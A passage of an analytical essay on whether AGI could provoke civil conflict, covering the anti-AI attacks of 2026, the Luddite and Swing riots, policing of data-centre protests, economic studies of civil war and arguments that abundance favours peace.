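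When a harm has no clear culprit, Veilleux-Lepage expects anger to turn to visible targets, including chief executives, data centres and the local politicians who approve them. As executives hire guards, some of the anger should shift to officials who have none. The attacks of April 2026 fit this account, but almost any attack over AI would fit it, because the available targets are all people or buildings. The theory would be easier to test if it also predicted where violence should be rare.

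Veilleux-Lepage accepts that hundreds of millions of people have such grievances while only a handful have allegedly attacked anyone, and so presents the grievances as conditions that make violence possible, not as sufficient causes. Whether they could lead to war depends as much on their variety as on their number. A farmer who fears for a well, a parent suing a chatbot company and someone who expects human extinction may all hate AI companies, but they want different things. Such people can demonstrate together against a shared enemy, but to form an army they would need to agree on what they would accept as victory.

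### Upheaval before AGI arrives

Jedlička objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, leave out the people who would resist. These accounts describe only feedback loops that make matters worse. In them, nobody notices the loss of influence, forms a movement and forces a change of course, although people did so repeatedly during industrialisation. Kulveit and colleagues do argue that AI would help security forces suppress a revolution, but this answers the objection only if suppression becomes effective before resistance does.

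In Jedlička's alternative, AI divides society into two large blocs. "AI-loyalists" would include the owners of AI, their employees and suppliers, and everyone else whose living depends on the industry. "Anti-AI radicals" would come from people who have lost work or independence and received nothing in return. A civil war between these blocs is easier to imagine than a contest between a few thousand owners and everybody else, because both sides would be large. It would also resemble older conflicts between groups with different sources of income. Jedlička expects less trouble in the European Union, where stronger social protection might absorb the shock.

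The paper's most original claim is that belief in the approach of AGI could cause an upheaval before anyone builds it. In the same way, a sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", by analogy with the technological singularity, the point at which AI development is supposed to transform everything. The reaction has to be strong enough to change how people develop, use or govern AI, so protest alone would not qualify. It might even prevent AGI altogether.

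This extends the logic of preventive war to people who have made no such calculation and might be wrong about how near AGI is. But the same belief could just as well make people give up. In *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, Combs (2026) reports the view that talk of AI as inevitable can create desperation. That is plausible for a few people, but many others may stop paying attention. Jedlička does not estimate how likely either response is. Jedlička also accepts that disempowerment could proceed quietly for a long time before a revolution erupts, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order, so the argument rules out very few futures. Its case against a smooth transition rests largely on history, especially two English revolts against machines.

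### The Luddites and Captain Swing

In 1811 textile workers in Nottinghamshire began breaking the knitting frames they blamed for low pay and poor work. They destroyed nearly 1,000 frames in the first three months, and the movement spread to Yorkshire and Lancashire. The Luddites, named after their mythical leader Ned Ludd, were better organised than most rioters. They met in secret, swore oaths and attacked at night. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers, and in 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. That April, armed guards drove off a large band of Luddites at Rawfolds Mill in Yorkshire, and two of the attackers died. Others murdered a mill owner, William Horsfall, a few weeks later. The authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813, and the movement faded.

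The Swing riots were much larger. Conversable Economist (2019) quotes the economists Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth, who put the number of riots at 3,000 between the summers of 1830 and 1832, the largest popular unrest in England since 1700. Farm labourers mainly broke threshing machines, but they also burned farmhouses and sent threatening letters signed by an imaginary Captain Swing. Separating grain from its husks by hand had been the main rural work in winter. A threshing machine driven by horses or water could finish in weeks the work that had kept labourers busy for months.

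Riots and threshing machines might have appeared in the same places for some other reason, such as poverty. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, address this by using differences in soil between parishes. The amount of heavy soil in a parish affected whether farmers adopted the machines, and unrest could not have changed the soil. Caprettini and Voth compare parishes by how much machine use they would expect from the soil, and conclude that threshing machines were an important cause of the riots. The method assumes that heavy soil did not encourage rioting in any other way, which is hard to prove because soil also affects what farmers grow and how many labourers they hire.

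Caprettini and Voth find that the same machines led to less rioting where labourers could get other work, and more where enclosure, the conversion of common land into private property, had already impoverished them. The American Economic Association's *Kill the machines* (2020), in which Voth compares the unrest to a wildfire, stresses that it was never just resistance to technology. This supports both sides of the wider argument, because new technology did cause violence, but how much depended on people's material circumstances. In a post for LSE, the two economists recommend welfare and alternative jobs over slowing the technology down. AGI could make that advice harder to follow. A labourer who lost the winter threshing could sometimes find work in a nearby town, but AGI might replace workers in towns too.

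Neither revolt became a civil war, and the reasons are fairly clear. The rioters mostly wanted better wages and fewer machines, and most had no plan to govern the country. They had few firearms. No important politician or general led them and no regiment changed sides, so the army could deal with one district at a time. The Swing rioters do not seem to have killed anyone. The courts had 19 of them hanged and sent nearly 500 to Australia, according to the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé.

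Violence short of war also got some results, which gave people less reason to escalate. Some farmers raised wages or put their machines away. An earlier version of Caprettini and Voth's paper found that for decades afterwards, areas hit by the riots adopted technology more slowly and produced fewer patents. Opponents of AI could delay a project in the same way, but they would find it harder to slow the whole industry, because a company that can't build in one county can build in another, or abroad.

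### The attacks of 2026

The two best-known attacks happened within a week of each other in April 2026. On 6 April someone fired 13 bullets into the home of Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis who had supported a data centre in his district, and left a note reading "No data centers". Nobody was hurt. The FBI was investigating, and Moneywise reported that police had made no arrests in the first days after the shooting. Without a suspect, the note is the only public evidence of the motive.

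Prosecutors allege that a 20-year-old man from Texas threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, on 10 April. He then allegedly went to the company's headquarters and threatened to burn it down and kill anyone inside. Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* says federal prosecutors charged him the same month, but these allegations were made before any trial. Two days after the fire, police arrested two other people over a gunshot near the same house, on suspicion of negligently firing a weapon, not of political violence.

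The alleged motive for the San Francisco attack was fear of human extinction, rather than poverty or a lost job. The Soufan Center describes a suspect who moved from an interest in AI safety to this fear and then to praise for martyrdom. Police also found a document that called for the killing of AI executives and investors. De Garis expected this fear to lead to assassination and sabotage. He also forecast that violence would draw moderates in, but here they distanced themselves from it. The suspect had belonged to a group that wants a pause in AI development, and that group rejected the attack, as did many other critics of AI.

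Local officials have faced more threats than attacks. Inside Towers' *Data Center Opposition Gets Ugly* reports that a county councillor in Indiana said a hoax emergency call had sent police to her family's home while she was at a meeting about a data centre. In January 2026 police in Troy, Illinois, arrested a resident accused of threatening to shoot officials or contractors. Prosecutors in El Centro, California, charged a 22-year-old with a felony over alleged online threats to a developer, according to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *El Centro resident arrested for allegedly making online threats against data center developer*. Clara Broekaert, an analyst at the Soufan Center quoted by the Miami Herald, has seen threatening talk increase since early 2024 and says it increasingly names the officials who approve projects.

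Other cases show how loosely the label "anti-AI violence" can apply. AlterNet, summarising a report in The Guardian, lists an Italian influencer arrested over an alleged plot inspired by Kaczynski. It also lists two self-described ecofascists who attacked a mosque in San Diego, a target unrelated to AI, and cited "AI slop" (low-quality AI-generated material) among their reasons. In GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), Jordyn Abrams, an extremism researcher at George Washington University, separates movements whose goal is to destroy technology from older movements that borrow complaints about it. The San Diego attackers seem to belong to the second group, so counting them as part of an anti-AI movement would exaggerate its size.

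### Lawful opposition is much larger

Hundreds of local groups opposed data centres in 42 American states by the end of 2025, according to Data Center Watch research cited by the Soufan Center. They complain mainly about water, noise, pollution, electricity bills and secret negotiations. Michigan Public (2026) reports that residents near a data centre Meta is building in Louisiana describe tap water that looks like rust, and that some cities have had to hold their meetings outdoors to fit everyone in. Communities also study one another's campaigns (Fortune, 2026). Malaysia had its first protest at a data centre building site in February 2026, and opponents in Spain have gone to court.

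These are quarrels over material things, and people rarely need to believe in AGI to join one. Newser's *Data Center Backlash Upends Local Politics Nationwide* reports that opponents helped block or delay an estimated $98 billion of projects in one three-month period of 2025, more than in the previous two years combined. The city councils of Chandler and Tucson, in Arizona, unanimously rejected large proposals. Residents who can stop a data centre by turning up to council meetings in large numbers have little reason to shoot at a councillor, so these successes may be the best current protection against violence.

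It protects less well against people who fear extinction. A council can refuse planning permission, but it can't stop a laboratory in another state from training a model. Someone convinced that the whole industry must stop within a few years may think local victories are irrelevant. Few people believe this, and the great majority of them campaign peacefully, but they have the weakest material reason to settle.

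### How far this is from an armed conflict

The attacks in Indianapolis and San Francisco killed nobody, so they are far below UCDP's threshold for an armed conflict, which is 25 battle deaths a year. Anti-AI violence in the United States also lacks the named organisation and the dispute over government or territory that UCDP requires.

Even taken together, American extremist attacks in 2025 did not amount to an armed conflict. ISD's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026) counts 39 attacks and 35 foiled plots that year, linked to extremist movements, online radicalisation or personal grievances. The attacks killed 50 people and injured 162. The death toll was twice UCDP's threshold for armed conflict, but the attackers had no common organisation or aim.

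The violence so far has been small, but that is weak evidence that it will stay small. *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026), an assessment for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares the record so far with how earlier terrorist causes emerged. The comparison is sensible for the near future because terrorism needs only a few committed people, but even several years of terrorism would lack most of what a war requires. Opponents of AI have some of the conditions that turn grievance into fighting, since they have harms to point to and people to blame. But many still have working channels of redress, and the violent ones have no leaders whom others follow and no organisation that could replace a member after an arrest.

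### Public opinion and lost jobs

*Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) reports that 52 per cent of Americans worry about AI. In an NBC poll of March 2026, unfavourable views of AI exceeded favourable ones by 44 points among people aged 18 to 34, while men over 50 were slightly favourable. This age gap matters for violence because young men do most of the fighting in most conflicts, though the poll did not measure what respondents would do.

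Abrams cites a study that found a robust association between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. The fear may not cause the support, since people who distrust institutions in general might be more inclined to both. Approving of violence in a survey is also far easier than committing it. In a December 2024 Emerson College poll, 41 per cent of voters aged 18 to 29 said the killing of the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare was at least somewhat acceptable, but no wave of similar killings followed. The Soufan Center found some messages of support for the man accused of attacking Altman's home, but far fewer than after the UnitedHealthcare killing.

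Most of the evidence on how AI will affect jobs comes from forecasts. Heath cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI able to do work indistinguishable from a person's could eliminate 300 million jobs worldwide. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has warned that half of entry-level office jobs in fields such as law and finance could disappear within one to five years. The World Economic Forum expects all causes, not only AI, to displace 92 million jobs by 2030 and create 170 million. Past losses were much smaller. Heath quotes a figure of about 400,000 jobs lost to automation in the United States between 1990 and 2007, or roughly 24,000 a year, and the people who lost them did not take up arms.

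If the larger forecasts come true, that experience will be a poor guide. The Soufan Center expects the real scale of violent resistance to become clear only as job losses accelerate. Blame could spread even faster than the losses. Jedlička points out that whether the public believes AI caused a round of layoffs matters more than whether it did, and companies encourage that belief when they blame AI for their own bad decisions. Lost income may also make people easier to recruit, but only if there is a group or movement for them to join.

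### Treating protest as extremism

American security agencies have started to treat opposition to technology as a category of threat. WIRED's *US law enforcement warns of "anti-tech extremism" as AI hatred grows* describes more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and regional intelligence centres, and finds the category worryingly broad. A column in The Blaze discusses one such bulletin from Philadelphia, which warned that violent extremists were probably interested in attacking data centres but acknowledged that the authorities had no specific information about any plan to do so in the area.

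*AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) reports that AI industry groups have spent months lobbying for companies and federal agencies to exchange more information about American citizens. Krištopaitytė reports that Anthropic was developing a system to track anti-AI activism. Heatmap News reports that after the shooting in Indianapolis, a trade group for data centres blamed the "heated and false language" of its opponents. The Heatmap reporter objected that many of the complaints about data centres are true.

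Police have also arrested people who threatened nobody. Tom's Hardware (2026) counted at least 37 people arrested while protesting against data centres so far that year, most of them peaceful. One was a farmer in Oklahoma who spoke for a few seconds too long at a public meeting. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes both threats to officials and arrests of residents. Each can make the other worse, because frightened officials call the police sooner, and people who see a neighbour arrested may decide that public meetings are a waste of time.

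AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change — with violence* reports that researchers including Mauro Lubrano, who has written a history of anti-technology extremism, warn that monitoring peaceful protesters could push more people towards violence. The history of the anti-nuclear movement offers some support for this. In 1977 French police killed one demonstrator and injured more than a hundred at the site of the Superphénix reactor, and parts of a largely peaceful movement then turned to sabotage. The sociologist Dieter Rucht compared several countries and found that governments avoided the worst escalation when they talked to opponents early and made concessions. But governments may also respond more harshly to movements that are already violent, so the comparison can't show how much of the escalation the police caused.

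Officials have to investigate someone who draws up a list of people to kill, but they can do that without keeping files on everyone who attends a planning meeting. Groups that want AI paused or regulated are often the first to notice when a member begins to talk about violence, and their members are less likely to call the police if the police already regard them as suspects.

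## Wealth as a motive: what studies of civil wars show

Threshing machines caused less rioting in English parishes where labourers could find other work, which suggests that people weigh what they might gain from violence against what they could earn peacefully. Economists have tested this idea on civil wars, mostly in poor countries. Their results are the best evidence that material conditions drive war, but wealth affects violence in two opposite ways.

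The opportunity cost of fighting is the income a person gives up by becoming a fighter. A coffee picker who joins a guerrilla band gives up their wages, so higher wages should mean fewer recruits. The rapacity effect works in the opposite direction, with violence rising when there is more wealth to seize. A boom can raise both wages and the value of the loot, so knowing that a country has grown richer is not enough to predict whether it has become safer.

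### Why it matters who gains

In *Workers, Warriors, and Criminals*, Dal Bó and Dal Bó (2008) work out which effect is stronger in a small economy that sells its goods at world prices. The economy has one industry that uses a lot of capital for each worker, such as oil, and one that uses a lot of labour, such as coffee. People can also live by taking what others produce, for example by stealing car stereos or joining a guerrilla army that taxes a territory. Fighters compete for the same loot, so each new one adds less to the total taken. People leave ordinary work for fighting until a fighter takes no more than a worker keeps.

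If the capital-intensive industry becomes more productive, it expands and draws capital and workers from the labour-intensive industry. That industry releases more workers per machine than the growing one can use at the old wage, so wages fall and capital earns more. People then lose less in wages by fighting and gain more loot, so more of them fight. A productivity gain in the labour-intensive industry raises wages and reduces fighting.

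One of Dal Bó and Dal Bó's examples has 100 workers, and *F* fighters take a share *F*/(150 + *F*) of everything the others produce. Let *w* be the wage and *C* the total income from capital. Output is *C* + *w*(100 − *F*), so each fighter gets 1/(150 + *F*) of that. Each worker keeps 150/(150 + *F*) of the wage. The two are equal when

*F* = *C*/*w* − 50.

The number of fighters therefore depends only on the ratio of capital income to the wage. If *C* is 60 times *w*, 10 people fight. The table shows what happens when either industry becomes more productive, with a starting wage of 100.

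| Change | Wage | Fighters | Share of output taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 | 6% |
| Labour-intensive industry 5% more productive | 110 | 2 | 1% |
| Capital-intensive industry 5% more productive | 95 | 19 | 11% |
| Capital-intensive industry 10% more productive | 91 | 30 | 17% |

In the last row, total output is 9 per cent lower than at the start even though the technology has improved, because 20 more people have stopped producing anything.

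Violence can rise even when wages rise. In the short run, owners can't turn an oil rig into a coffee farm, so an oil boom may raise wages a little and income from capital a lot. If wages rose by 10 per cent and income from capital by 50 per cent, *C* would be 82 times *w* and the number of fighters would rise from 10 to 32. So even if AGI raised most people's pay, this model would predict more conflict if the owners' income grew faster.

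The model also suggests that unconditional payments may not prevent fighting, because a person who gets the same payment whether working or looting has no more reason to work than before. A wage subsidy does give people more reason to work. In the last row of the table, a 10 per cent subsidy, funded by a tax on capital, would cut the number of fighters from 30 to 15. Universal payments look more effective under the earlier formula for the revolution constraint, which assumes that people who revolt lose them. A government could try to stop payments to convicted rebels, but rebels who weren't caught would keep theirs. Wage subsidies, however, do nothing for people whose labour nobody wants to hire.

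### Coffee and oil in Colombia

In *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, Dube and Vargas (2013) tested these predictions on Colombia's civil war, which began in the 1960s as a communist insurgency. By the 1990s the war involved left-wing guerrillas, the government and right-wing paramilitaries, though the army and the paramilitaries often worked together. Their data are counts of guerrilla attacks, paramilitary attacks, clashes and deaths in more than 950 municipalities from 1988 to 2005.

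Dube and Vargas tested whether changes in the world price of coffee changed violence more in Colombian municipalities that grew a lot of coffee, and did the same for oil. They used world prices because fighting in a single municipality could hardly affect them. Simply comparing rich and poor municipalities would prove little, because fighting itself makes places poor.

Coffee prices fell by 68 per cent between 1997 and 2003. In the average coffee-growing municipality, compared with places that grew none, this led to 18 per cent more guerrilla attacks, 31 per cent more paramilitary attacks, 22 per cent more clashes and 14 per cent more deaths. Wages and working hours also fell further in the coffee areas, which is consistent with lost income leading people to join armed groups.

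Oil prices had the opposite effect. They rose by 137 per cent between 1998 and 2005, and paramilitary attacks rose by 14 per cent more in oil-producing municipalities than elsewhere. Local governments in oil areas received more royalties, and armed groups kidnapped more politicians and community leaders, which suggests they wanted the money. Coal and gold followed the same pattern as oil, while sugar, bananas, palm oil and tobacco followed the pattern of coffee.

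Satellite images showed no extra coca planting in the coffee areas, which is evidence against the rival explanation that ruined coffee farmers turned to coca, the raw material of cocaine, and that the drug trade brought the violence. The study is convincing evidence that poverty and loot made the war in Colombia worse, but it doesn't show that they could have started a war, because all the groups it covers had formed before coffee prices collapsed.

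### Whether hard times start wars

Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti (2004), in *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, studied 41 African countries between 1981 and 1999. They too had to separate the effect of income on war from the effect of war on income, and they used rainfall to do it. War could not have caused a dry year, but a dry year cut national income because farmers in the median African country irrigated only 1 per cent of their cropland.

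"Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict" found that when growth in African countries fell by five percentage points, the probability of a civil conflict in the following year rose by more than 12 points. That is a large effect, since these countries were in conflict in 27 per cent of the years studied. The researchers were surprised to find that it was no smaller in the richer or more democratic countries.

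The estimate is less reliable than its size suggests. Rainfall predicted growth only weakly, with a test statistic of 4.5 where economists usually want at least 10. Rain may also affect fighting in other ways, such as by washing out roads, though Miguel and colleagues tried to rule these out. The economist Antonio Ciccone objected to their use of year-to-year changes in rainfall, because a very wet year is usually followed by an ordinary one, which then looks like a drought. Satyanath and Miguel (2011), in *Re-examining Economics Shocks and Civil Conflict*, replied that the result holds when they use the level of rainfall, but conceded that rain had predicted growth less well since 2000. Later research that built on their method disagreed with them about democracy, finding that slow growth raised the risk of civil war in autocracies but had no effect in democracies. This difference matters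 a good deal when applying the result to the United States.

The strongest challenge came from *Economic Shocks and Conflict* (Bazzi and Blattman, 2014), which covered a much wider set of countries. It found that changes in export prices had no effect on whether new conflicts began, even when the changes were large and the country was already at high risk. Rising prices did make existing wars slightly shorter and less deadly. These findings count against the idea that a richer state is a more tempting prize, because higher revenues should then have started wars. They fit better with governments spending the money on fighting rebels, and with fewer people wanting to join the rebels. In a 2011 draft, Bazzi and Blattman also suspected that journals had given a misleading picture by favouring studies that found an effect.

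Ciccone (2025), in *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, reanalysed Bazzi and Blattman's data on 118 low- and middle-income countries from 1957 to 2007 and traced part of the disagreement to the way they averaged prices. Bazzi and Blattman weighted each product by its recent share of a country's exports. If coffee farmers flee as unrest builds, and coffee falls from half of exports to a quarter, the average changes even if no world price has. It therefore mixes the effect of prices with the effect of the unrest. With fixed weights, Ciccone found that a typical rise in farm prices (one standard deviation over three years) cut the risk of a civil war starting by about 30 per cent.

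This is the best evidence so far that farm incomes affect whether wars begin, and it uses the threshold of 1,000 battle deaths. But the result depends on the method, because when Ciccone tracked only each country's main farm export, the effect over the whole period was too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2020), in *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?*, found 376 relevant studies and pooled the 46 that used changes in world prices as a natural experiment. Prices had no effect on conflict when all products were taken together, because the effects of different products cancelled out. A rise of one standard deviation in farm prices reduced conflict by 0.021 standard deviations, while the same rise in oil prices increased it by 0.010. These effects look small partly because they are for a rise of one standard deviation, and prices can move by much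 more. In an earlier draft, Blair and colleagues calculated that the 190 per cent rise in coffee prices between 1993 and 1998 would have reduced attacks in the coffee areas of Peru and Colombia by 55 per cent.

The result for farm products varies a lot between studies, and it is no longer statistically significant under a method that accounts for this variation and is better suited to predicting new cases. Differences in who gets the income can explain some of this variation. In research that Blair and colleagues cite, higher banana prices made conflict worse only where large plantations grew the fruit, not where small, more labour-intensive farms did. The same product can therefore bring peace or violence, much as Dal Bó and Dal Bó predict.

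Studies of minerals suggest that wealth also has to be easy to take. Higher prices for hand-dug diamonds and gold increased conflict slightly, even though this mining employs many people. Higher prices for the output of commercial mines had no effect. Rebels can carry off a bag of diamonds, but to profit from a modern mine they would need engineers, fuel and a buyer. Only four estimates cover commercial mines, so the evidence for this difference is tentative.

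### Poor people or weak states

In nearly all studies that compare countries, civil wars start more often in poor ones. In James Fearon and David Laitin's 2003 estimates, a country poorer than nine-tenths of the others had about an 18 per cent chance of a civil war starting within a decade. The chance was 11 per cent for a country of middling income and 1 per cent for one richer than nine-tenths of the others.

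James Fearon and David Laitin disagree with Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler about why poor countries have more civil wars. Collier and Hoeffler emphasize how much young men could earn in peacetime. They found more wars in countries with slow growth, few boys in secondary school and a reliance on raw material exports. Fearon and Laitin think individual earnings matter less than the strength of the state. They argue that poor governments have weak armies and few roads, so a few hundred rebels can survive in the hills. They also found more wars in mountainous countries. Miguel and colleagues see the two explanations as complementary, since a weak state gives poor young men a real choice between farming and fighting.

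In the countries these researchers studied, poverty and weak government usually occurred together, so their effects are hard to tell apart in the data. AGI might separate the two, leaving most people with low wages under a government with plenty of money, good roads and excellent surveillance. Such a country would be in danger of civil war if Collier and Hoeffler are right. If Fearon and Laitin are right, it would be about as safe as rich countries are now, as long as the government stayed united and could tax the new wealth.

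Simeon Djankov and Marta Reynal-Querol, in *Poverty and Civil War* (2010), argue that poverty may not cause civil war. The link between income and war disappeared when they compared each country only with itself over time. It also disappeared when they compared different countries but accounted for their history, using measures such as European settlers' death rates from disease and population density in 1500. In their view, colonial history left some countries both poor and prone to war.

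Comparing a country only with itself might miss a real effect, because national income usually changes slowly and the effect might not show up within a few decades. Djankov and Reynal-Querol's objection also doesn't apply to the results from Colombia and Africa, since a drought or a fall in the coffee price has nothing to do with a country's colonial past. But those results concern sudden losses, so their argument still weakens the claim that lasting poverty leads to war. It also suggests that impoverishing the people of Sweden would not give Sweden the politics of a country with a long history of coups and rebellions.

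### Inequality between groups

If wealth motivates war, war should be more common in unequal countries. The evidence for this is weak when researchers measure inequality between individuals. Neither Collier and Hoeffler nor Fearon and Laitin found a consistent link between income inequality and civil war, though Miguel and colleagues warn that the data on inequality in Africa are too limited to settle the question.

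Inequality between ethnic or regional groups looks more dangerous. Two countries could each have half their people earning 10 and half earning 30, which gives both a Gini coefficient, the usual measure of inequality, of 0.25. In the first country, each of two ethnic groups has as many rich people as poor, so both groups earn 20 on average. In the second, everyone in one group earns 10 and everyone in the other earns 30. The poor in the second country have a common language, a home region and leaders of their own, and they can see which group has more.

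Lars-Erik Cederman, Nils Weidmann and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch tested this in *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War* (2011) by combining maps of where ethnic groups live with estimates of economic output in each area. Groups much richer or much poorer than the national average were more likely to fight the government. A rich region may want to stop paying for the rest of the country, as many Slovenes and Croats did before Yugoslavia broke up. Cederman and other co-authors had earlier found that groups without a share in central government rebel more often, especially if they have recently lost it.

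Northern Ireland suggests that this can happen in a rich democracy. Catholics there faced discrimination in jobs, housing and local elections, and about 3,500 people died in three decades of violence. Fewer than 500 died in the worst year, so the violence never reached the threshold for a war, which is 1,000 deaths a year, but it passed the threshold for an armed conflict many times.

These findings make a war between society and an AI-enabled elite look less likely, because the people who lost income to AGI would belong to every region, religion and ethnic group. A programmer in Seattle and a lorry driver in Alabama might both lose their jobs and still vote for opposing parties. The risk would be greater if the losses matched an existing division, such as if one region received most of the income from AI and an ethnic minority elsewhere suffered most of the job losses. A region with the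 leading AI companies might also try to secede to avoid sharing the proceeds. In either case the fighting would probably be between regions or ethnic groups, with rich and poor people on both sides.

### Reasons to fight that have little to do with wealth

*Do Working Men Rebel?* (2011), by Eli Berman and three colleagues, found that insurgents in Iraq, Afghanistan and the Philippines attacked government and allied forces less where unemployment was higher. If low incomes produced rebels, those places should have had more attacks. Checkpoints and raids might explain the result, since they put people out of work as well as stopping attacks. Poor people may also sell information about insurgents for less money. Either way, the number of people without work did not limit these insurgencies, which perhaps needed only a few committed fighters.

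Some people take risks for a cause even when they could get the material benefits without taking those risks. The political scientist Elisabeth Wood found that peasants who helped the rebels in El Salvador's civil war often farmed land that landlords had abandoned, but so did neighbours who hadn't helped. Those who helped talked about injustice, revenge for murdered relatives and pride in standing up to people who had humiliated them. Wood interviewed them during and after the war, and people may remember nobler motives than they had. Still, greed can't explain why they risked death, because they could have farmed the land without helping the rebels.

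Honour and status can also move people to kill. *Killer Incentives*, a study of German fighter pilots in the Second World War by Voth and three co-authors, found that when the armed forces' daily bulletin praised a pilot, his former comrades, now serving elsewhere, began to shoot down more aircraft. The less skilled of them also died more often, though nobody had paid them to take the extra risk. Richard Ned Lebow's *Why Nations Fight* (2010) attributes most wars since 1648 to a desire for standing or revenge, and only a minority to security or material interest. That count may understate material motives, because scholars have to judge motives from the record, and a king who wanted a province for its taxes would have had good reason to talk about honour.

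Fear for one's own safety is another motive, often hard to separate from wealth. Colombia's paramilitaries grew out of armed bands that landowners and drug barons organised in the 1980s against guerrilla extortion, to protect their lives as well as their property. Security companies guarding data centres could grow in a similar way if attacks became common and owners stopped trusting the police.

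Christopher Blattman, who worked on the price study with Bazzi, lists five causes of war in *Why We Fight* (2022). Three are familiar from Fearon: uncertainty about the other side's strength, commitment problems and leaders who don't bear the losses of war. The other two are rewards people get from fighting itself, such as glory or revenge, and mistaken beliefs about the enemy. Blattman doesn't include poverty, though he accepts that it makes wars worse once they have begun. He points out that poor rivals also have a lot to lose by fighting, so poverty alone doesn't stop them from reaching a deal.

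The bargaining example partly supports this. If the prize is worth 100 and each side's cost of fighting falls from 10 to 2, perhaps because unemployed fighters give up so little, the range of peaceful deals shrinks from 20 to 4 but doesn't disappear. Low wages therefore make peace more fragile, but war still requires another cause on Blattman's list. If Ciccone is right about farm prices, though, income matters more to the start of wars than Blattman's account suggests. One reason might be that a sudden loss of income temporarily weakens the government and gives rebels a brief opportunity, which is itself a commitment problem.

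### How far the findings apply to AGI

AGI resembles an enormous gain in a capital-intensive industry. In the earlier example of the bargain between rich and poor, it raised the owners' income from two-thirds of total wages to 29 times total wages. Dal Bó and Dal Bó's formula predicts that every worker would turn to looting long before that point, so its numerical predictions aren't useful here. But its prediction that such a gain leads to more looting is still a fair warning, and the results for coffee and oil support it.

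However, the prediction holds only if fighting is more labour-intensive than the economy as a whole. Dal Bó and Dal Bó prove that it reverses if fighting uses more capital per worker than the rest of the economy, because a boom that raises the price of capital then makes fighting more expensive too. People rebelling with rifles would still meet the condition, but an army of drones would not, and low wages would do little to help anyone who needed expensive machines to rebel. When Dal Bó and Dal Bó add a government that hires people to enforce the law, the combined number of looters and enforcers still rises after a gain in capital-intensive industries. Robot police, however, would let a government enforce the law without taking workers away from other work.

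The wealth from AI may also be hard to carry away. A data centre is more like a commercial mine than a bag of diamonds, and higher prices for commercial minerals did not increase conflict. Armed groups in Colombia could get oil money through local officials and their budgets. If governments taxed AI heavily, rebels might similarly try to capture the tax revenue, though Bazzi and Blattman's results suggest that the government would use the same revenue to defeat them.

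The size of the effects carries over least well. Miguel and colleagues say that their method does not suit industrialised countries, where a dry year hardly affects national income. The countries in Blair and colleagues' sample were on average 40 per cent as rich as the world as a whole and two-thirds more prone to conflict. The Colombian figures, such as the 18 per cent rise in guerrilla attacks, are percentages of existing violence, so they imply no attacks in a country without guerrillas. Nelson (2023) finds that when farm incomes fall, only the dominant rebel groups are likely to start more fighting. If the same holds elsewhere, mass unemployment would be most dangerous where a strong armed organisation was ready to recruit, and the opponents of AI have no such organisation.

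For a rich country, the more useful starting point is Fearon and Laitin's 1 per cent chance of a civil war in a decade. If AGI tripled that chance to 3 per cent, any government would be alarmed, but peace would still be much more likely than war. Nobody can say whether tripling is roughly right, because rich countries have been peaceful while most of their people had jobs worth keeping, and no researcher has been able to observe a strong, wealthy state in which most people's labour was worth almost nothing.

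The evidence applies more directly to poor countries, where governments are weak, armed groups already exist and many people live from farming or hand-dug minerals. If AI raised demand for the tin and tantalum used in electronics, some of which people dig by hand in countries at war, Blair and colleagues' results suggest that the higher prices would bring somewhat more violence to the mining areas. If those countries also lost export jobs to automation abroad, armed groups would find it easier to recruit. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) observe in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that work on advanced AI and war deals almost exclusively with the great powers. Yet these economic studies give most reason to expect wars far from the owners of AGI, between people who might never have used it.

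## Whether AGI would end scarcity or make seizure pay

The wars in these studies happened in economies where goods were limited and most people had to work for a living. AGI might change both conditions. If machines could make almost anything cheaply, people might have less to fight over. But wealth that comes from machines and land may be easier to seize than wealth that comes from people's work.

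### The argument from abundance

The engineer Eric Drexler has argued for years that abundance would favour peace. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), he imagines two parties who each hold half of a total of 1. If the total grows by 50 per cent and one party takes 90 per cent of it, the other falls from 0.5 to 0.15 and has good reason to resist. If the total grows a thousandfold, the same split leaves the other party with 100, or 200 times what it had. Billionaires could still be far richer than everyone else, building starships while the world's poorest people had orbital spacecraft. Drexler thinks that fighting over resources in the South China Sea would look absurd to anyone who expected such growth.

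An essay with the same title, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024), adds that extra wealth matters less to people who already have a lot. It measures satisfaction by the logarithm of wealth, so that doubling a fortune is worth no more than doubling a modest salary. Suppose each party can accept half of the new total or try to grab 90 per cent, and a failed attempt destroys all the growth and leaves the attacker with the original 0.5. If wealth has grown by 50 per cent, accepting half gives 0.75 and a successful grab gives 1.35. With a chance of success *q*, the attempt is worthwhile if

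*q* × ln(1.35 / 0.75) > (1 − *q*) × ln(0.75 / 0.5),

which requires *q* to be above 41 per cent. If wealth has grown a thousandfold, accepting gives 500, success gives 900 and failure still gives 0.5, so *q* has to be above 92 per cent.

This result depends on the assumption that fighting destroys the growth. If a failed attempt instead leaves the attacker with 10 per cent of the larger total, *q* has to be above 73 per cent whether wealth has grown by half or a thousandfold, because growth multiplies every outcome by the same amount. Abundance therefore discourages a grab only to the extent that the grab puts it at risk. An elite that was 99 per cent sure of winning would attempt a grab in all of these cases.

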